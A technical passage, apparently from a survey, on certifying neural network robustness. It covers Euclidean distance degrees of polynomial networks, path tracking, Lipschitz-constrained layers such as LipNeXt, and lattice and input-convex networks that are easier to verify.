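The random γ keeps paths from colliding. For the target x² + 1 = 0, the two paths never meet if γ = i, but if γ = 1 they both reach zero at t = 1/2, and the tracker cannot distinguish them.

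The certification algorithm runs this procedure for each rival class, discards non-real solutions, and records the smallest distance from ξ. It certifies the input if that distance exceeds ε.

### A two-input example

One of the paper's examples has two inputs, two squaring neurons and two scores:

f₁ = 2(x₁ + 2x₂)² + (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 2

f₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂)² + 2(3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1.

Setting them equal gives the hyperbola (x₁ + 2x₂)² − (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² + 1 = 0. For any input outside a thin exceptional set, the distance to this hyperbola has four complex critical points. This number is the Euclidean distance (ED) degree of the boundary.

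The number of real critical points depends on the input. Let p = x₁ + 2x₂. For the input (−3, 0), eliminating the other unknowns leaves

5p⁴ + 8p³ − 16p² − 2p + 3 = 0,

which has four real roots. For (−1, 0), it leaves 5p⁴ + 4p³ + 4p² + 2p − 1 = 0, which has two. The second class wins at all three inputs in the table.

| Input | Real critical points | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0.249, 0.973 |
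| (−2, 0) | 3 | 1.226, 1.265, 1.964 |
| (−3, 0) | 4 | 2.128, 2.160, 2.256, 2.959 |

The last row shows why the algorithm looks for every critical point. Both 2.128 and 2.160 are local minima of the distance. A local search that found only the point at 2.160 could wrongly certify a radius of 2.15.

Alexandr and colleagues give the origin as an example of an input with two real critical points. That count is correct, but both scores equal 3 at the origin, so it lies on the decision boundary and has no robustness to certify.

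### How the ED degree grows

For a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, activation zᵈ and generic weights, the ED degree is

d(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹), where m is the smaller of n and h.

For squaring this is 2m, and for cubing it is 3(2ᵐ − 1). Only the smaller of n and h matters because a layer of h neurons computes at most h combinations of the inputs. If h is below n, changes in the remaining directions do not affect the scores, so moving to the nearest point involves no change in those directions.

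With s hidden layers, the scores have degree D = dˢ. If every layer has at least n neurons, the ED degree is

D(1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

If the first layer has at least n neurons and every later one has a single neuron, it is only

D(1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

In that bottleneck network, the later layers compute a polynomial in a single number, P(x). The boundary therefore splits into dˢ⁻¹ separate surfaces. P is constant on each surface, and each contributes as much as a one-layer network would.

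For a squaring network on images with 784 pixels, the formulas give:

| Hidden layers | ED degree |
|---|---|
| One, with 20 neurons | 40 |
| One, with at least 784 | 1,568 |
| Two, with at least 784 and 1 | 3,136 |
| Two, with at least 784 each | 2(3⁷⁸⁴ − 1), or about 10³⁷⁴ |

A second wide layer therefore makes it infeasible to list every critical point. No general formula is known for layers of intermediate width, so Alexandr and colleagues computed some small cases numerically. The two formulas give lower and upper bounds.

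| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | One-neuron bottleneck | Computed | All layers wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | square | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | square | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | square | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | square | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | square | 24 | 328 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | cube | 63 | 333 | 657 |

The position of the narrow layer matters. With three inputs and cubing as the activation, layers of 3 and then 2 neurons give 333, while layers of 2 and then 3 give 81. In the second case, the first layer passes on only two combinations of the inputs, and the wide formula also gives 81 for two inputs.

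Some ED degrees reported for networks refer to something other than the decision boundary. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (2026) gives 13 for squaring networks with three inputs and either one or two hidden neurons, but this concerns the distance from a given polynomial to the nearest one the network can represent. For the decision boundary, the formula gives 2 with one hidden neuron and 4 with two.

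### Fewer real solutions

Only real critical points can be nearest points, and there are usually far fewer of them. Non-real solutions come in pairs, and nothing forces the roots of a typical polynomial to be real. Alexandr and colleagues calculate the expected number for random networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. With one input it is

d/√(2d − 1).

For d = 100, the expected number is about 7, while the complex count is 100. With n inputs, the expected number grows at most like d^(n/2), while the complex count grows like dⁿ.

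This result describes growth as the activation's degree increases with the number of inputs fixed, and the constant in front is unknown, so it is of little use for a squaring network with 784 inputs. It also doesn't make the algorithm faster, because we can't tell in advance which paths will end at real solutions.

### What the two discriminants detect

The ED discriminant is the set of inputs for which two critical points merge. In the two-input example, it is a curve of degree six that passes through (−2, 0). Crossing the curve there changes the number of real critical points from two to four. The robustness radius still changes continuously, because it is the distance to a surface. At (−2, 0), the merging points are 1.265 away, and the nearest point on the surface is a different one, 1.226 away.

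The parameter discriminant is the set of weights for which the ED degree is lower than usual. A quadratic boundary in the plane has ED degree 4 if it is an ellipse or hyperbola, 3 if it is a parabola, and 2 if it is a circle or two crossing lines. With more inputs, we can write the boundary as xᵀAx + bᵀx + c = 0 and let r be the number of distinct non-zero eigenvalues of A. The ED degree is usually 2r, but it is 2r + 1 for surfaces that resemble a paraboloid and 2r − 2 for those that resemble a cone. A sphere has ED degree 2 in any number of dimensions.

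Training could aim for such weights. Alexandr and colleagues trained a squaring network on XOR, a standard four-point classification problem, with a penalty that favours degenerate boundaries. They report that the boundary moved towards two crossing lines and the ED degree fell from 4 to 2. But the degree falls only if the weights satisfy the condition exactly. A hyperbola very close to two crossing lines still has ED degree 4, so training would need a final step that sets the weights to exact values.

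### Self-attention without softmax

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, normally uses softmax, which is not a polynomial. Lightning self-attention leaves softmax out. Its input X is a table with one column for each of t tokens and d numbers per token, and its output is

VX(XᵀAX),

where V and A are weight matrices. Every output is cubic in the inputs. Alexandr and colleagues added a linear layer with two scores and computed the ED degree of the boundary for many shapes and ranks of the weight matrices.

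| Inputs (t × d) | Generic cubic surface | Self-attention, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 7 to 39 |
| 6 | 189 | 7 to 143 |
| 8 | 765 | 7 to 479 |
| 9 | 1,533 | 7 to 895 |
| 10 | 3,069 | 7 to 1,155 |

All the values are below those of a generic cubic, but the largest still grows about thirtyfold between 4 and 10 inputs. The number of entries in each token affects the values more than the number of tokens does. With ten inputs, the largest value was 1,155 for two tokens of five entries each and 117 for five tokens of two entries each.

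The value is 7 when each token is a single number, regardless of how many tokens there are. In this case, the boundary has the form |x|²(w·x) = constant for some vector w, so rotating the input around w leaves the boundary unchanged. All critical points therefore lie in one plane, and adding inputs creates no new ones. With a single token and the most restricted weights, the value stays at 12 because the boundary depends on only three combinations of the inputs.

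To find the solutions, the program picks a random point and chooses the bias and the test input so that the point is critical. It then moves the weights and the test input around closed loops. When they return to their starting values, the point may have moved to a different solution, which the program adds to its list. The program stops when further loops produce no new solutions, so the counts are supported by numerical evidence but not proved.

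In a separate experiment on a network with four inputs and an ED degree of 17, Alexandr and colleagues sampled 15,000 test inputs on each of several flat slices. Some regions had nine real critical points. The largest network in these experiments had only ten inputs.

### Does a high ED degree make verification hard?

The ED degree counts the solutions that one method has to find. It is not a lower bound on the work of every algorithm, as a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons shows. After a rotation that makes A diagonal, with eigenvalues σᵢ, and turns ξ and b into ξ′ and b′, the critical-point equations give each coordinate as

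xᵢ = (ξ′ᵢ − λb′ᵢ)/(1 + 2λσᵢ).

Substituting these into the boundary equation leaves one equation in λ. With 784 inputs it can have 1,568 solutions, but the one for the nearest point lies in the interval of λ where every denominator is positive. B always decreases as λ rises on that interval, so about 50 rounds of bisection find the zero to roughly double precision. Only exceptional inputs, such as the centre of a circle, need separate treatment. In the two-input example, requiring positive denominators selects the point at distance 2.128 and rejects the one at 2.160.

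For higher degrees, branch and bound also avoids listing critical points. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, use it for networks that multiply linear functions of the input together. On a box where each input zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, they replace the score difference g by

g(z) + α[(z₁ − l₁)(z₁ − u₁) + … + (zₙ − lₙ)(zₙ − uₙ)].

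Each product is zero or negative inside the box, so this is a lower bound on g. If α is large enough, the bound is also convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Halving every side of the box divides the largest possible gap between the bound and g by four, so repeated splitting eventually decides the question.

For the squared version of the hand-checked network, the condition f < 2.5 means that g = 2.5 − 2x₁² − 2x₂² must be positive. If both inputs lie between −0.75 and 0.75, setting α = 2 makes the lower bound on g the constant 2.5 − 4 × 0.75² = 0.25, which is positive, so the condition is proved without a split.

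Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another set of colour photographs. Their networks have far more inputs than those in the ED-degree experiments. Their specification limits the change to each pixel separately. A Euclidean certificate with radius r covers such changes only up to r/√n per pixel for an image with n pixels, which is r/28 when n = 784. Like any method that splits the input region, theirs can still need exponentially many boxes.

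### When path tracking counts as a proof

Alexandr and colleagues tested their algorithm on 160 problems with eight inputs, one hidden layer of 6 or 10 neurons, and squaring or cubing activations. They planted a counterexample just inside the allowed distance in half the problems, and the algorithm rejected all 80 of these. It rejected 34 of the other 80 and certified the remaining 46. On average, it took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per problem for the squaring networks and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds for the cubing networks.

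The ED degree did not predict these times well. The formula gives 189 for cubing with 6 neurons and 765 with 10, yet the wider network was slightly faster. A likely reason is that the start system depends on the degree and the number of inputs, so the tracker follows the same number of paths for both widths, and more of them end without reaching a solution in the narrower network.

Passing these tests does not prove soundness. If the tracker misses the nearest point, the computed radius is too large and the certificate may be false. The tracker can miss the point when it takes too long a step and jumps to a neighbouring path. The program also treats a solution as real if its imaginary part is below a tolerance, so a rounding error could make it discard a real solution. The software used, HomotopyContinuation.jl, does noncertified path tracking, according to *Validated numerics for algebraic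 path tracking* (2024).

One remedy is to check the solutions afterwards. *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (Breiding, Rose and Timme, 2020) added to the same software a function that proves a computed solution is close to a true one. The program in *alphaCertified* (2010) can also prove that two solutions are distinct and that a solution is real.

A formula for the ED degree can show that the list is complete, which these checks do not. If the formula gives a maximum of 1,568 critical points and the program has certified 1,568 distinct ones, none is missing. For intermediate widths and self-attention, the expected count comes from path tracking, so the comparison would be circular.

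The alternative is to certify the paths themselves. *Certified numerical homotopy tracking* (Beltrán and Leykin, 2009) presented the first implementation that does not rely on heuristics. *Robust certified numerical homotopy tracking* (2011) extends the guarantee from exact real numbers to rational arithmetic, which a computer can carry out exactly. Other methods use interval arithmetic. Certified trackers compute a region that provably contains each path (*Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking*, 2025). The robustness experiments did not use a certified tracker.

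The critical-point equations can also miss the nearest boundary point when it is a sharp point, where the gradient is zero. Suppose the boundary is x₂² = x₁³ and the input is (−1, 0). The nearest point is the tip of the curve at (0, 0), at distance 1, but it does not satisfy the first equation. The system has no real solution, so the recorded distance stays at its initial value of infinity and the algorithm would certify any radius. Random weights almost never produce such a boundary, but a sound verifier should rule it out by checking whether B and its gradient can be zero at the same point.

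### What carries over to ReLU networks

The argument for ignoring the other classes holds whenever the scores are continuous, so robustness is also a distance problem for ReLU networks. Inside one linear region the boundary is flat, and a flat surface has ED degree 1. The difficulty comes from the number of regions and the way the boundary pieces join, which is also the source of the hardness results for ReLU. In the hand-checked network, the boundary f = 1.5 is three line segments. The nearest point to the origin is (0.75, 0), in the middle of one segment. For other inputs the nearest point can be a corner, so a verifier also has to check the ends of the pieces.

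Alexandr and colleagues suggest that the ReLU counterpart of the ED discriminant is the set of inputs where the nearest point switches from one flat piece to another. They leave networks with piecewise polynomial activations, which would have both curved pieces and many regions, to future work.

Tropical geometry gives ReLU networks a polynomial description of a different kind. It replaces addition by taking the maximum and multiplication by ordinary addition, so a tropical polynomial is the largest of several linear functions. In 2018, Liwen Zhang, Gregory Naitzat and Lek-Heng Lim showed that a ReLU network with integer weights is the difference of two tropical polynomials. For the hand-checked network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) − x₂, which leads to

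f = max(2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂, x₁, x₂) − x₂.

So at every point on the boundary f = 1.5, at least two of the terms 2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂, x₁, x₂ and x₂ + 1.5 tie for the maximum. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) summarises this result, which also gives an upper bound on the number of linear pieces in the boundary. The description is exact, but the number of terms can grow as fast as the number of regions.

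*Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) applies the idea to verification. It encloses a network's possible outputs in sets that are defined by tropical inequalities and need not be convex. On an example with two inputs and two outputs, the method proves a robustness property, although the enclosing set has 2.5 times the area of the true range. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) uses a version of the idea with non-integer weights to design controllers and the functions that prove them stable.

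Curved surfaces also appear in the semidefinite relaxation of ReLU. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) shows that the relaxation of a least-squares version of the attack problem amounts to projecting a point onto a hyperbola. The resulting certificate is exact for networks with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, but usually too conservative for networks with several.

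## Choosing an architecture that is cheap to verify

If a network has not yet been trained, its designer can also restrict its weights so that a certificate takes almost no extra computation. The most common restriction limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Others give the network a special form, such as a convex function, so that checking some specifications takes only a few linear programs or evaluations.

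### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, because each layer stretches a change by at most its own constant. With Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the norm of W, meaning its largest singular value, and the constant of the ReLU is 1. Ten linear layers of norm 1.5 with ReLUs between them therefore have a bound of 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. If every linear layer has norm 1, the bound is 1 at any depth.

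The product of the layers' norms is often a loose bound because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.5, and the next does the opposite. The product of their norms is 2.25, but together they multiply both coordinates by 0.75. An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector. The hidden weights of the hand-checked network are √2 times an orthogonal matrix, and its output weights also have norm √2. The product is therefore 2, which equals the network's steepest slope.

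ReLU can also make the product of the layer norms a loose bound. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but both of its layers have norm √2, so the product is 2. Networks with a constant of 1, called 1-Lipschitz networks, therefore often use activations that preserve length, such as the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts numbers in pairs.

### From a margin to a certified radius

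Suppose a classifier's list of scores F has Lipschitz constant L. Its margin m is the highest score, F_c, minus the second highest. For any rival class j, the difference F_c − F_j is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so an input change of length r changes the difference by at most √2·L·r. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

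r < m/(√2·L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.354. This is well above a common test radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), which requires a margin of 0.2. With the ten layers of norm 1.5, a margin of 0.5 would give a radius of 0.006.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other distances too. If every input may change by up to r at once, the radius is m/(2L), with L measured in the same way. Brau and colleagues emphasise that the certificate takes a single run of the network. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance that a certificate is false.

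*LiST* (2026) argues that fixing L at 1 often keeps a network from producing large margins. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged, so any benefit of a larger L must come from its effect on training, where common loss functions depend on the absolute size of the score differences.

### Keeping each layer's constant at 1

Ordinary training would soon push the norms away from 1, so most constructions let the optimiser change a free matrix and compute the layer from it. In every row of the table except the last, A and V are the free matrices. An inequality P ≤ Q between matrices means that Q − P has no negative eigenvalue. T is a diagonal matrix. In its simplest version, each diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of VᵀV.

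| Construction | Layer | Condition it enforces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), where Aᵀ = −A | WᵀW = I | matrix inverse |
| Matrix exponential (SOC) | W = exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A | WᵀW = I | several terms of a series |
| LOT | W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | WWᵀ = I | matrix square root |
| Cholesky | W = C⁻¹V, where CCᵀ = VVᵀ and C is triangular | WWᵀ = I | triangular factorisation |
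| Block reflector (BRO) | W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | WᵀW = I | inverse of a smaller matrix |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | W = V T^(−1/2) | WᵀW ≤ I | row sums of VᵀV |
| CPL and SLL | x − 2V T⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b) | VᵀV ≤ T | norm of V or row sums of VᵀV |
| Sandwich | √2 Aᵀ ReLU(√2 Bx + b) | AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I | Cayley transform of a larger matrix |

For example, if A has rows (0, −1/2) and (1/2, 0), the Cayley construction gives W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), the Cholesky construction typically takes half as long as Cayley.

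AOL only rescales the columns of V. If V has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its norm is about 1.62. The row sums of VᵀV are 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. (The square root is essential because dividing by the sum would turn a single weight of 1/2 into 2.) The new matrix has norm 1, but it shrinks vectors in one direction to 41 percent of their length. This makes the product bound loose, although Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

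SLL stands for SDP-based Lipschitz layer, a design from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Its guarantee follows from the LipSDP constraint on changes in a ReLU's input and output, Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. If VᵀV ≤ T, the squared length of the layer's output change is at most

|Δx|² − 4 Σ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ)/Tᵢ ≤ |Δx|².

With one input, V = 1 and no bias, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|. The output has the same length as the input, even though the layer contains a ReLU.

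### How accurate are these networks?

The next table uses figures that Hu and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share that it also certifies at radius 36/255. The last two columns are for networks trained with additional synthetic images.

| Construction | Clean | Certified | Clean, extra images | Certified, extra images |
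|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| SOC | 76.3% | 62.6% | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| LOT | 77.1% | 64.3% | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Cholesky | – | – | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | – | – |
| CPL | 78.5% | 64.4% | – | – |
| SLL | 73.3% | 64.8% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| BRO | 81.6% | 70.6% | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 88.2% | 79.2% |

In the last column, the six constructions other than LipNeXt are within 2 percentage points of each other. The Cayley construction gained 16 points between the two sets of experiments, which used different network designs and training images. The choice of matrix identity therefore seems to matter less than the rest of the design and the training data.

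Sandwich layers are missing from the CIFAR-10 results. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7 percent of images, while an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2 percent.

A designer can also trade clean accuracy for larger certified radii. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) does this by changing the margin in the training loss. At radius 108/255, the AOL network in the table certifies 49.0 percent of images, while LipNeXt, which has much higher clean accuracy, certifies 43.3 percent.

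### Certificates for billion-parameter networks

LipNeXt extends the 1-Lipschitz approach to networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters, trained on the ImageNet photographs. It keeps the weight matrix orthogonal throughout training, rather than computing an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one. Each step multiplies the matrix by exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ. Because the steps are small, I + Δ + Δ²/2 is usually an accurate enough approximation of exp(Δ). If the norm of Δ is 0.05, this approximation changes the squared length of a vector by at most about 1.6 parts per million. These errors add up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

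LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at each position. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

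With 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt classifies 57.0 percent of ImageNet test images correctly and certifies 41.2 percent at radius 36/255. The paper reports a lead of about 3 points over earlier work, counting only networks trained without synthetic images. The BRO network, trained with synthetic images, had already certified 40.7 percent with 86 million parameters. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which certifies 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. Increasing LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1.

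LipNeXt has about 14 times as many parameters as VGG16, the largest network in the 2025 competition results, and each of its certificates takes one run of the network. But the formula assumes exact arithmetic and norms of exactly 1, and Hu and colleagues trained the network in a 16-bit number format. If each of its 32 blocks had a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product of these constants would be about 1.03, and every radius would have to shrink by about 3 percent. A rigorous certificate needs an upper bound on the actual norms and an allowance for rounding when the network runs.

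The accuracy of 57.0 percent is low compared with ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which exceed 80 percent. The limit on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself explain this. Suppose every training example of class A is at least 2r from every training example of class B, and let g(x) be half of the distance from x to the nearest B example minus half of the distance to the nearest A example. Each distance changes by at most 1 when x moves by 1, so g is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least r at every A example and at most −r at every B example. A classifier that uses the sign of g is therefore correct on all training examples, with a certified radius of at least r.

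It is hard to find a network that approximates such a function and also works on new images. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that fitting the training data generally seems harder for these networks than generalising from it. Enlarging the network doesn't solve this by itself. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset.

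### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network builds its output from N linear functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N by taking minimums and then a maximum:

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of (min over i in sⱼ of ℓᵢ(x)).

Each set sⱼ lists the functions in one minimum. ReLU layers can compute both minimums and maximums, so this is still a ReLU network. The hand-checked network has the lattice form max(0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 2x₁), with one function in each set. The tent map on [0, 1] is min(2x, 2 − 2x), with both functions in a single set.

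Upper limits are easy to verify. The output exceeds b only if all the functions in at least one set exceed b at the same input. Checking each set means testing whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, so the whole check takes about M linear programs, plus a few more for borderline cases. For example, the tent map could exceed 1.1 only where 2x > 1.1 and 2 − 2x > 1.1. That would require x to be above 0.55 and below 0.45, which is impossible.

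Lower limits are harder. The output falls below a only if every set contains at least one function below a. With two functions in each set, there are 2ᴹ ways to choose one from each. But the N hyperplanes ℓᵢ(x) = a divide the input space into regions, and within each region the same functions are below a. A verifier can therefore go through the regions and check all M sets in each. With d inputs, the number of regions is at most

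C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N hyperplanes. For N = 64 and two inputs, this is 2,081, while 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses this kind of argument to prove that lattice networks can be verified in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. The same is true of general networks if their depth is also fixed, but the exponent in their region count, nʰᵈ, includes the number of hidden layers, while the exponent for lattice networks depends only on the number of inputs. Even so, with 15 inputs and N = 64, the formula for lattice networks allows about 2 × 10¹⁴ regions.

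If the number of inputs can grow, proving a lower bound on the output is as hard as 3-SAT. To encode a 3-SAT formula, we give each clause its own set of functions, with 1 − xᵢ for each plain variable and xᵢ for each negated one. The output then falls below 1/2 somewhere on the cube [0, 1]ⁿ exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

In *Fast BATLLNN*, Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) built a faster verifier for specifications that limit each output separately. It roughly halves the exponent of N, from 2d to d. They tested it on 240 lattice networks with two inputs and 256 to 16,384 neurons, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. The table shows the results on four processor cores.

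| Tool | Problems solved | Average speed advantage of Fast BATLLNN |
|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times |

Fast BATLLNN took 17 seconds for all 240 problems. The comparison favours it somewhat, because most of the general tools could not read the lattice structure directly, so Ferlez and colleagues had to convert the networks to a form with many unnecessary zero weights. The general tools have also improved since 2021. Fast BATLLNN was not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition, so the competition does not provide a current comparison.

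In a separate test on 32 cores, using random networks with N = M = 64, Fast BATLLNN solved every problem with up to 30 inputs, far more inputs than one would expect from the worst-case count. Some problems with larger N timed out. On average, half the specifications were upper limits, and the search for a violated lower limit can stop at the first bad region.

The lattice form can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, but it may be much larger than a deep network. A network that composes ten tent maps needs 20 hidden neurons and produces 1,024 pieces, each with a different linear function, so the lattice version needs N = 1,024. Fast BATLLNN also cannot directly verify a classifier's robustness, because that requires comparing two outputs. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that it could enter only the competition's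 lattice benchmark.

Lattice networks work better for small controllers, because these controllers have few inputs and their specifications often limit each output separately. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) extends the approach to the states a linear system can reach under such a controller.

### Convex and monotone networks

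A ReLU network is input-convex if all weights after the first layer are non-negative. The first layer's neurons are convex functions of the input, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights preserves convexity, as does applying a ReLU. The hand-checked network is input-convex because both of its output weights are 1.

A single linear program finds the exact minimum of such a network's output, whatever the network's depth. The program replaces each neuron y = max(0, z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. This relaxation is exact because raising y above max(0, z) never lowers the output. Verifying a lower bound on the output therefore takes polynomial time.

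Finding the maximum of an input-convex network is still hard. For a given graph, the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges is an input-convex network with two neurons per edge. Its maximum on the cube from 0 to 1 is reached at a corner, where the sum counts the edges between nodes with value 0 and nodes with value 1. Maximizing this count is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. So if a two-class network decides by the sign of one convex score, robustness is easy to verify for inputs with a positive score but can be hard for inputs with a negative one. With several classes, the difference between two convex scores need not be convex, so this advantage disappears.

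Froese and colleagues prove that some Lipschitz constants also become tractable. Computing the constant takes polynomial time if distance is the sum of the changes to all inputs, and is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of inputs d if distance is the largest change to any one input. Both results follow from convexity. Along any straight line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so it is steepest far from the origin, where the biases no longer matter. The steepest slope in a direction v is therefore the output at v of the same network with all biases set to zero. That output is also convex in v, so its maximum over all directions of length 1 lies at a corner of the unit ball. The ball has 2d corners for the first distance, each with a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1, and 2ᵈ corners for the second, with every entry 1 or −1.

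In the hand-checked network, the first list gives outputs of 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the second gives 2, 2, 0 and 0, so both constants are 2. The second list has 32 entries for a network with five inputs, but it is far too long for one with 3,072 inputs.

If the first layer's weights are non-negative too, the network is also monotone, so raising an input never lowers the output. On a box, the output is therefore highest at the upper corner and lowest at the lower corner, and interval arithmetic finds both values exactly at any depth. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁) ranges from 0 to 3 when x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. Computing these bounds takes only two evaluations of the network, but the guarantee is useful only when the correct output never falls as any input rises.

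### Other norms and other specifications

To convert a Euclidean certificate to a limit on each input, we again divide its radius by √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the test radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness steps if only one value changes, but only about 0.65 of a step per value if all of them can change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says that the same kind of conversion, applied to randomised smoothing, gives state-of-the-art certificates for changes to every value.

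The hand-checked network shows the same effect. Its output is 0 at the centre of the square, and the corners are √2 away, so the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 2 gives only the bound f ≤ 2.83. If distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the constant is also 2, but the corners are only 1 away, so the bound is f ≤ 2.

Architectures that use attention are hard to constrain. Brau and colleagues note that standard layers except attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. Even without softmax, self-attention is cubic in its inputs, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. LipNeXt uses other parts of transformer design but omits attention.

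A margin certificate, like any proof of local robustness, does not show that the answer is correct. Many safety specifications, such as those for the ACAS Xu advisories, require a particular output over a large region. Proving such a specification from a Lipschitz constant requires a grid of tests, like the one for the hand-checked network, and that grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs.
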